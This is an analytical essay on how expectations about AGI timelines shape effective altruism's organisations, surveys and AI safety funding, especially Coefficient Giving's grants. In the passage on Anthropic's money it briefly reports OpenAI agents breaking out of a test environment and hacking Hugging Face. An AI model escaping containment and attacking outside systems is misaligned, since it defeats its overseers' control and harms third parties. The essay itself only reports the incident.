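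The Centre's leaders don't necessarily have long timelines. They may think that a larger EA would be useful whenever AGI comes, or that other organisations can do the urgent work. When 80,000 Hours announced its shift, the Centre's chief of staff wrote that the two organisations might disagree about particulars but agreed that AI risk was critically important. He expected the Centre to fill some of the gaps that 80,000 Hours left. 80,000 Hours had pointed to the Centre and two careers services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, as places where broader work would continue. Part of the apparent disagreement about AGI is therefore a division of labour, and the effect on the movement as a whole was smaller than the effect on 80,000 Hours.

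### MacAskill's proposal

In 2025 MacAskill proposed that EA make "the transition to a post-AGI society" a major part of its mission. He was responding to two attitudes among effective altruists. Some thought EA had done its job by drawing attention to AI and could now fade away, while others wanted to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill wanted to keep those causes and AI safety but add several neglected ones, including preventing small groups from using AI to seize power, deciding what character AI systems should have, working out whether AI systems can be harmed, and planning how to govern space.

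He suggested that at least 30% of EA's teaching material should cover causes outside the traditional list, and that perhaps half of the movement's online debate should be about the transition to AGI. About 15% of members would work mainly on the newer causes at first, rising to 30% or more.

The proposal depends on AGI being fairly near, but not on catastrophe happening soon. MacAskill expected AI to change the world enormously over the next ten years, but thought there was a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI would take longer. He planned to keep his own focus for five years and then reconsider. He accepted that most of the new causes would be less useful if AGI were only about three years away, and comparatively more useful if it came later or more gradually.

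Someone who expects an AI catastrophe soon would have good reason to reject much of the proposal. MacAskill acknowledged that his two main arguments might seem very weak to a person who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because preventing the takeover would then matter far more than anything else. Planning how to share power in a world with AGI is a higher priority for people who expect humans to keep some power.

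MacAskill gave shorter timelines as one of five reasons to put more effort into improving EA's culture than into enlarging the movement, because recruitment and fundraising usually take years to produce results. He still valued growth, but gave it less priority than the Centre, which was making it the cornerstone of its strategy at the time.

MacAskill made a similar calculation for student groups. A typical member is about 20 and needs around three years of preparation before contributing much to AI safety, so a student who joined in 2025 would start to be useful in 2028. If AGI arrives soon after that, the student would have little time to help with technical safety, but questions about how to live with AGI would still be open. He therefore doubted that AI safety groups should replace EA groups at universities, which he understood was happening. He thought the best counterargument was that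 interest in AI was booming and EA groups would miss out on it.

One reader feared that the new causes might be impossible to finish in time. Understanding whether an AI can suffer may require solving the problem of consciousness, for example, which could take decades. The reader thought people who built careers on these causes might become overconfident about their solutions and less willing to support a long pause in AI development. MacAskill replied that partial progress is worth having and that the first bit of extra time is the most valuable. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the time available, stretching a burst of rapid AI progress from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty:

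log(1 / 0.5) = log(20 / 10) = log 2

Both changes double the time available, but the shorter delay is much easier to achieve. This is a reason to start work even if AGI is near. That reason doesn't apply if, as the reader feared, a problem has to be completely solved before AGI arrives.

### What leaders wanted more of

A survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security provides the best evidence that people with different timelines make different choices. In February 2026 the organisers asked them whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The average across all 59 people was −0.14.

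This difference could be a reasonable response to longer timelines. If researchers have more time to align AI, a takeover becomes less likely, and other problems deserve a larger share of the money. But people who expected AGI sooner also tended to rate the overall danger higher, so the difference may partly reflect how dangerous they thought AI was. The groups were also small. The published dates imply that between 15 and 29 people named 2032 or earlier.

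The question's wording was also a problem. One reader suspected that some attendees had assumed a fixed budget, where more for one danger means less for another, while others had assumed a growing one and wanted more spent on almost everything. A person could therefore answer "less" on misaligned AI because it already had more money than other fields, not because they were less worried about it.

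Attendees agreed much more about the danger of people using AI to take over. Of the 59 attendees, 43 (73%) wanted more resources for this danger, and the average score was +0.78. Work on making the future better, beyond avoiding disaster, scored +0.51. These answers are close to MacAskill's priorities, although some attendees had read memos arguing for those priorities before they took the survey.

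Attendees also chose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, government policy, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. People who expect a catastrophe soon might favour advocacy because they think research can't succeed in time, but people with long timelines might also favour it if they think researchers already have enough money.

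Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees of the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run EA organisations or otherwise lead and support the movement. On average, they wanted 26.8% of EA's money to go to AI, 15.7% to global health and 14.7% to farmed animals. The AI share was about the same as in a similar survey of leaders in 2019, while the shares for global health and farmed animals had risen.

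The 2024 attendees were slightly more likely to disagree than agree that EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas. Agreement was significantly higher in 2023, by more than a point on a seven-point scale. The 2024 organisers chose whom to invite with EA's branding and funding in mind, so the drop may reflect who attended rather than people changing their minds.

Attendees reported that their organisations could productively use another $86.25 million in total over the following year. The average was $7.84 million, which implies 11 organisations, and the median was $5 million. For hiring over the next five years, they rated leadership and strategy most useful, at 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training least useful, at 3.0. They tended to rate technical skills below management and media experience.

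None of this shows that attendees expected AGI soon, because organisations with any goal need money and good managers. One set of answers fits poorly with short timelines. Attendees valued filling a junior post at about $272,000 to the organisation, but valued an equally promising recruit to the movement at about $2 million over a lifetime. Someone who expects human work to matter much less after 2030 should put little value on the later decades of that career, so the lifetime figure seems too high unless the few years before AGI are worth far more than ordinary ones. But attendees had only 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several said they found such questions very hard.

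### The organisations that kept their focus

Much of EA continued to do work unrelated to AI. Evidence Action, which runs health programmes in poor countries, reached more than 200 million people in 2025, according to *EA Organization Updates January 2026* (2026). Anima International, an animal welfare group, contributed over 33,000 of the 236,520 responses to a European Commission consultation. The *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) for August reports that GiveWell made a grant for water and sanitation in eastern Congo and South Sudan, and that Wild Animal Initiative chose 13 new research projects. The Centre for Effective Altruism's Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined.

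These organisations are good evidence that EA as a whole has not reorganised around AGI, but weaker evidence about what their staff believe. A specialist in water treatment could expect AGI in 2030 and still think preventing diarrhoea is the most useful thing she can do before then.

For 2026, Rethink Priorities sought funding for global health and animal welfare alongside new projects on AI strategy and the minds of AI systems. It plans to expand its health and animal teams too in 2027, partly to deal with priorities that transformative AI is creating. The prospect of AGI can therefore change how people work on an older cause without making them abandon it.

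AI safety increasingly recruits outside EA. Olvera lists BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, among a handful of such routes into the field. Of the statements about AI that Rethink Priorities showed the leaders at the 2024 forum, they agreed most strongly that the field should include many more people who are not into EA. They also thought that most outreach about AI should leave out EA's ideas, and that leading universities should have separate groups for EA and AI safety.

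### How recruitment could change the movement

A shift at 80,000 Hours could change EA's membership even if no existing member changes their mind. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, more than chose any other factor. They took the survey before the announcement, so nearly all of them had found 80,000 Hours when it covered a wider range of causes.

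Suppose 40% of newcomers used to put AI first. If that share rises to 70% among the 59% who come through 80,000 Hours and stays the same among the rest, then the overall share becomes

0.59 × 70% + 0.41 × 40% = 58%

The shares of 40% and 70% are invented. The true effect is probably smaller than the calculation suggests, because many of the 59% also had other routes into effective altruism. But a future survey could still find a big increase in concern about AI that had little to do with persuasion within the movement.

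80,000 Hours also influences who gets hired at other organisations. It surveyed 91 employers about its job board, and among the 45 that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come through the board. The board now highlights jobs that could help AGI go well, and the organisation spends somewhat less time finding jobs in health, climate and animal welfare. When it recruited for its own team in May 2026, it asked for people "who care about helping make advanced AI go well" (Koehler, 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now*). This requirement is sensible for the job, but it makes new staff less likely to question the strategy.

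Separate training programmes for AI safety could have the opposite effect on EA. A student who worries about AI can now join an AI safety group, take a BlueDot course and find a research job without calling herself an effective altruist. If many people do this, EA's remaining newcomers will be more interested in malaria and animals, and surveys of EA will show less concern about AI even while the number of people worried about it grows. One Summit attendee thought most AI safety fellowships already act as "internship programmes for the labs", so some of their trainees may join AI companies instead of EA organisations. No published survey is recent enough to show which effect is larger.

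### What each choice costs if the date is wrong

Whether an organisation should bet on AGI arriving soon depends on what it stands to gain or lose either way. Suppose that moving a year of staff time from other causes to AI does g units of extra good if AGI arrives within five years, and loses one unit if it doesn't. If p is the chance that AGI arrives within five years, the move is worth making when

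p × g > (1 − p) × 1, or p > 1 / (1 + g)

If g is 4, a 20% chance of AGI within five years is enough, so an organisation can reasonably reorganise around AGI while thinking it will probably take longer.

The value of g depends on how dangerous AGI is. Ingrid thinks AGI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and Tomás thinks 60%, so if they agree on the proportion by which the work reduces the danger, g is 12 times as large for Tomás. If g is 1 for Ingrid, approving the move requires at least a 50% chance of AGI within five years, while for Tomás it requires only about 8%. Ingrid put that chance at 60%, so they would make the same choice, and an outsider couldn't tell from it which of them was in charge.

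This calculation is greatly simplified, since safety work done too early may still be useful later. If AGI comes late, 80,000 Hours will have spent years without looking for promising careers in other fields, and some of the people it would have helped will have chosen worse ones. It could also lose credibility with readers who remember the 2030 date. If AGI comes early, the Centre for Effective Altruism will lose more than 80,000 Hours. A student who joins in 2027 and needs three years of preparation will start contributing in 2030, possibly after the most important decisions about AI.

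An organisation can limit the harm from a mistaken AI timeline by deciding in advance what would make it change course. untanglerfish, a Forum member, suggested that 80,000 Hours promise to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a set amount, or if models failed to reach a given benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said it would look for signs that its strategy was going wrong. Its May 2026 strategy commits it to change direction if it no longer considers AI the most pressing problem, but sets no date or benchmark for making that judgement.

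## Tracing the belief's effect on funders

Organisations that work on AI risk depend heavily on grants, and most of that money comes from a few donors. If those donors expected a catastrophe within a few years, their belief would affect the field more than the opinions of thousands of ordinary members. Critics often infer such a belief from donors' spending. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes people who see superintelligence as an urgent threat that dwarfs all other problems, and treats AI safety budgets as evidence of that view. Its examples include $336 million from Open Philanthropy, grants from OpenAI, and a British project funded by governments, industry and venture capital. Few people think the British government expects a catastrophe, so a large budget isn't enough to show that a funder does.

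### How much Coefficient Giving spends on AI

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (helping people enter the field). The organization expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

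AI's share of giving depends on the total. Open Philanthropy's *Press kit* puts the total at over $640 million for 2024, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts it at over $1 billion for 2025. The total for 2026 is less clear. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion. But its AI commitments, its biosecurity grants and the $1 billion it has promised to GiveWell's recommendations already exceed that, without counting grants for farm animals or housing. Some grants cover several years, which may explain the mismatch. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, also told Smith in late August that Coefficient Giving had already spent more than twice as much as in 2025, a pace that would bring the year's total to about $3 billion.

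| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI commitments | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| All giving | Over $640m | Over $1bn | Roughly $2bn to $3bn |
| AI's share | About 26% | About 35% | About 33% to 50% |

Longterm Wiki quotes an older analysis in which AI safety received $336 million, or 12%, of the $2.8 billion given since 2017. On these figures, AI's share had roughly doubled by 2024 and rose again in 2025. It may not have risen since, even though the dollar amount has nearly tripled.

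If AI had kept its 2024 share of a budget of $2 billion to $3 billion, it would have received between $525 million and $790 million in 2026. Growth in the total budget therefore accounts for between two fifths and three quarters of the increase in AI grants since 2024.

Some of that growth comes from richer donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the assets of its main funder, Good Ventures, had risen by about 50% since the end of 2023. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also wanted to give faster. Coefficient Giving was also increasing its grants after a slow year. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called its 2024 spending on technical AI safety "too slow" and blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointing returns from earlier grants. Better models then made it easier to test ideas about AI risk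 experimentally, and technical grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

The jump in 2026 is probably due more to timelines. In the March letter, Berger warned that AI grants might not grow dramatically that year because staff might spend their time helping create new organisations instead, but a few months later the grants were on track to triple.

### What it says about timelines

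Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, started funding AI work without assuming that transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) would arrive soon. In 2016 Karnofsky, who worked there, gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Berger and Oehlsen recall that estimate in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, and say they thought then, and still think, that the most likely results of AI were good. Berger told Smith that the early case for the work was "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

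Timelines at Coefficient Giving have since shortened. Berger at first doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as colleagues thought. In the March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that people with short timelines had predicted progress much more accurately. The later post on Coefficient Giving's AI work says that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, but that "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines". One team plans for AI arriving that soon, while the others plan for a range of dates. The post doesn't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

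The belief's effect on how quickly funders decide is easier to see. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, received an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Funders plan for more time in other grants, such as $68 million to Epoch AI over three years.

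AI timelines have also sped up spending on health. In July, Coefficient Giving raised an earlier commitment of $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected new donors to arrive (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that it needs much less charity, so money for malaria may do more good now than later. Berger and the head of the health programmes have different timelines.

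A foundation run by people like Tomás, who believe in near-term AI catastrophe, would probably not have increased its health commitment almost sixfold. A health programme that only just meets Coefficient Giving's current standard saves a year of healthy life for $100. Suppose each child it saves would normally gain 60 healthy years, but only five if AI kills everyone. With Ingrid's estimate of a 3% risk, the expected gain is about 58 years, and each year costs $103. With Tomás's estimate of 42%, it is about 37 years, and each year costs $163, well above the $100 standard.

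### A funder that published its odds

The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives, was unusually open about its beliefs. In September 2022 it published its own probabilities about AI and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed them substantially. It gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, it put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%. Applying that 15% to AGI by 2043 gives

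0.20 × 0.15 = 3%

This is the same as Ingrid's figure, but for AGI arriving within two decades instead of five years. The Future Fund was therefore far from expecting an AI catastrophe soon, yet AI was still one of its main priorities. FTX collapsed less than two months after the announcement, which ended the fund.

If Coefficient Giving published numbers like these, outsiders could see whether its AI budget had grown because its estimate of the danger had risen, because its timelines had shortened, or because it had more money.

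### Counting "doomer" money

When Sacks claimed in 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured, he cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who maps the groups working on AI risk. Fortune (2025) reported that Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors in EA. The donors included Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

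Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map gives a much larger total of $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving. The total mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projected commitments, so it is a poor measure of what donors have spent. If a foundation gives $10 million to a fund that passes on $8 million, counting both gives $18 million, although only $10 million left the donor. Projections are also uncertain. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, expects $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. It got that figure by doubling the increase shown on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June.

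About 71% of $2.879 billion is $2.04 billion. Adding the $351 million for 2025 to the older figure of $336 million puts Coefficient Giving's AI grants up to the end of 2025 at roughly $690 million. The remaining $1.35 billion would have to be money from 2026, promises for later years, or grants that Coefficient Giving doesn't count as AI safety.

A rival tally by the Bull Moose Project is larger. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes a New York Post article about the tally and calls the article deceptive. According to the article, a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Coefficient Giving has given away only about $7 billion in its history, for everything from vaccines to housing, so the $5.9 billion almost certainly includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI.

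For comparison, Berger and Oehlsen put spending on AI data centres in 2024 at over $200 billion. Weiss-Blatt's entire total would cover about five days of that. The grants could still buy considerable influence, since a policy campaign costs far less than a data centre. But neither that influence nor even an accurate total would show what the donors expect to happen.

### What a grant has to achieve

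Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. At $100 for a year of healthy life, that money would have to save 1.6 million healthy years to do as much good as a health programme that only just qualifies. If each person who would otherwise die loses 40 healthy years, this means 40,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, the grant has to remove this fraction of the risk of extinction:

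fraction = 40,000 / (8 billion × risk)

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Fraction of the risk the grant must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 32 million | 1 in 800 |
| 3% | 240 million | 1 in 6,000 |
| 25% | 2 billion | 1 in 50,000 |

The lowest risk is close to the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament, and the median AI expert's estimate was 3%. The highest matches the median estimate at the Summit on Existential Security, though that estimate also covered disempowerment and causes other than AI.

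A superforecaster could therefore support the grant if they thought it would remove slightly more than 0.1% of the risk. To justify the whole $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026, the spending would need to remove about 1/130 of a 0.4% risk. That is demanding but not absurd for the largest funder in a small field. At a 25% risk, the required fraction is more than 60 times smaller. No row in the table comes near the 50% that short-timeline doom requires.

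In every row, the grant has to cut the chance of extinction by the same 0.0005 percentage points. A higher risk makes that easier only if it includes more danger that research can remove. Someone who puts the risk at 95% because they think alignment is nearly impossible might expect the grant to achieve less than someone who puts it at 3% would.

The grant could also do harm, for example by making AI more capable. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy, wrote that tighter regulation might either reduce or increase catastrophic risks. If a grant has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is only a fifth as large as if it were certain to lower the risk. At a 0.4% risk, the grant would then have to be capable of removing 1 part in 160 of that risk. Such doubts weaken the case for the grant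 most for people who already think the risk is low.

Timelines affect when to spend. Suppose a foundation can spend $100 million now, or invest it at 7% a year and spend $122.5 million in three years. If AGI arrives before then, the money comes too late. With q as the chance of AGI within three years, waiting is better only if

(1 − q) × 1.225 > 1

so the foundation should spend now if q is more than about 18%. The risk of catastrophe has dropped out of the calculation, and people at 0.4% and at 25% would agree on the timing if they agreed about q. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, 18% over three years implies even odds within about ten. A funder can therefore have good reason to hurry with a timeline twice as long as a short one.

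The calculation leaves out that money spent in a hurry may buy less, and that research on later models may be more useful. Coefficient Giving gives another reason not to wait. It thinks money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

The 2022 tournament provides some evidence that people with low estimates support this spending. At the start and end, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on catastrophic risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share each time, except that superforecasters' final answers for the $50 billion put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

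A likely explanation for the exception is that only the $50 billion question didn't take existing budgets into account. Superforecasters may have thought that AI risk deserved less money than nuclear risk overall but was underfunded in 2022. If so, they might answer differently now that AI safety has several times as much money. The questions also covered only catastrophic and existential risks, so participants couldn't choose a cause like malaria instead.

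### One large funder and one outlook

According to the *Bulletin*'s figures, most AI safety funding comes from one funder. The amounts for 2025 add up to about $550 million, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. For 2026 the *Bulletin* expects about $1.8 billion, with Coefficient Giving's share falling to 56% because funding from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is growing faster. These percentages are rough because some money appears in more than one row.

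Concentration matters because grants can strengthen the worldview of the people who award them. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, notes that critics have called AI safety a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff partly blame the online subculture that grew up around Yudkowsky and LessWrong. They also point out that some of the feared harms lie in the future, which limits what anyone can learn about whether a strategy works. A funder that backs the wrong theory of AI risk may therefore not find out in time to correct it.

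Applicants whom Coefficient Giving turns down have had a few other funders to apply to, but these are small. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing after making more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. That total is less than a quarter of the single grant to Resolution. The fund's replacement starts with about $1 million. Lightcone Commons, a new programme, expects to give $20 million in 2026, but Moskovitz is among its first donors too.

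Coefficient Giving says in its defence that it funds people who disagree with it. Berger and Oehlsen mention two studies, both by groups it had funded, of whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that models could help people with little laboratory training, while the other found no substantial increase in risk. Coefficient Giving also held an essay contest to challenge its views on AI and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly disputed them. It funded the 11-against-11 study as well.

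This is good evidence that funders want to hear objections, but a prize costs much less than years of salaries. A better test would be whether organisations that think the danger is small receive large grants for several years. Outsiders would struggle to check this because, as Berger acknowledged in 2025, the public grants database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture and generally left out money from other donors. *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says Coefficient Giving wants global health to depend less on any single funder, partly to reduce "the risk of groupthink". The same reasoning applies more strongly to AI safety, where one funder provides over half the money.

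Funders who agree that AI is dangerous can still have very different aims. According to the *Bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, off-switches and other restrictions on AI. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds both safety research and work that makes AI more capable.

### Anthropic's money

Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from a Facebook fortune, but the next large source of funding may be AI companies. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year, about twice what the *Bulletin* expects from all funders in 2026.

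On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to go public. Fortune reported that month that each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can do this without losing control, because a single share they hold through their joint company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything.

It is unclear where the money will go. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" what to expect, since Anthropic's donors are separate individuals, and said it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Torres (2026), who considers EA a dangerous cult, predicts in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the listing will bring EA "billions and billions of dollars", arguing that Anthropic is basically an EA organisation. But Amodei doesn't identify as an effective altruist, and a donor who cares about AI safety can fund it without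 giving anything to EA.

The expected money is already affecting grants. Coefficient Giving is expanding AI safety organisations now partly to prepare them for new donors, though it says the amount and timing are unclear. If the money doesn't come, some of those organisations will have hired more people than they can keep. The Future Fund's grantees faced a similar problem in 2022, when their funding also depended on the value of one company.

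TNW sees a further danger in relying on AI shares. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One of the two organisations OpenAI asked to investigate was Redwood Research, which had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. TNW argues that if donors' wealth comes to depend on AI companies, a fall in share prices would cut the budget for this sort of scrutiny just when the need for it grows. That would be right if prices fell after a serious accident, but scrutiny would be less urgent if they fell because progress had stalled.

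Donors who hold AI shares also have a financial reason to avoid some grants. Suppose a foundation with $10 billion in Anthropic shares considers a $50 million campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI. If the campaign has a 1% chance of halving the share price, the expected loss on the shares is

1% × $5 billion = $50 million

so the campaign in effect costs this foundation twice as much as it would cost a donor with no shares. Selling the shares soon after the listing would remove that incentive, but donors who work at Anthropic would still have their jobs, colleagues and reputations to think about.

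Similar conflicts already exist. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, is an observer on its board, and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its rating method. The article treats three downgrades as a sign that the ratings aren't simply friendly, but criticizes SaferAI for not publishing a conflict-of-interest policy. Even MIRI had early links to the industry. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

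Williams thinks such ties make EA unfit to stop AI, while Sacks accuses EA-linked groups of trying to hold it back out of "doomerism". Some of the evidence for one charge counts against the other. Someone who expected AI catastrophe soon would probably want to halt AI development above almost anything else. Berger and Oehlsen want democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries, and they support work on AI's benefits as well as its risks. They also consider many proposed rules for smaller harms too restrictive. These views count against Sacks's charge and are roughly what Williams would predict. But Berger and Oehlsen also favour requiring large developers to adopt safety practices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply serve the industry.

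A funder may also decline to pay for a halt for reasons unrelated to money, since a donor with no AI investments could share MacAskill's doubts about it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare donors with similar timelines and p(doom) but different investments. If those with Anthropic shares gave noticeably less to campaigns for a halt, Williams would have a much stronger case.
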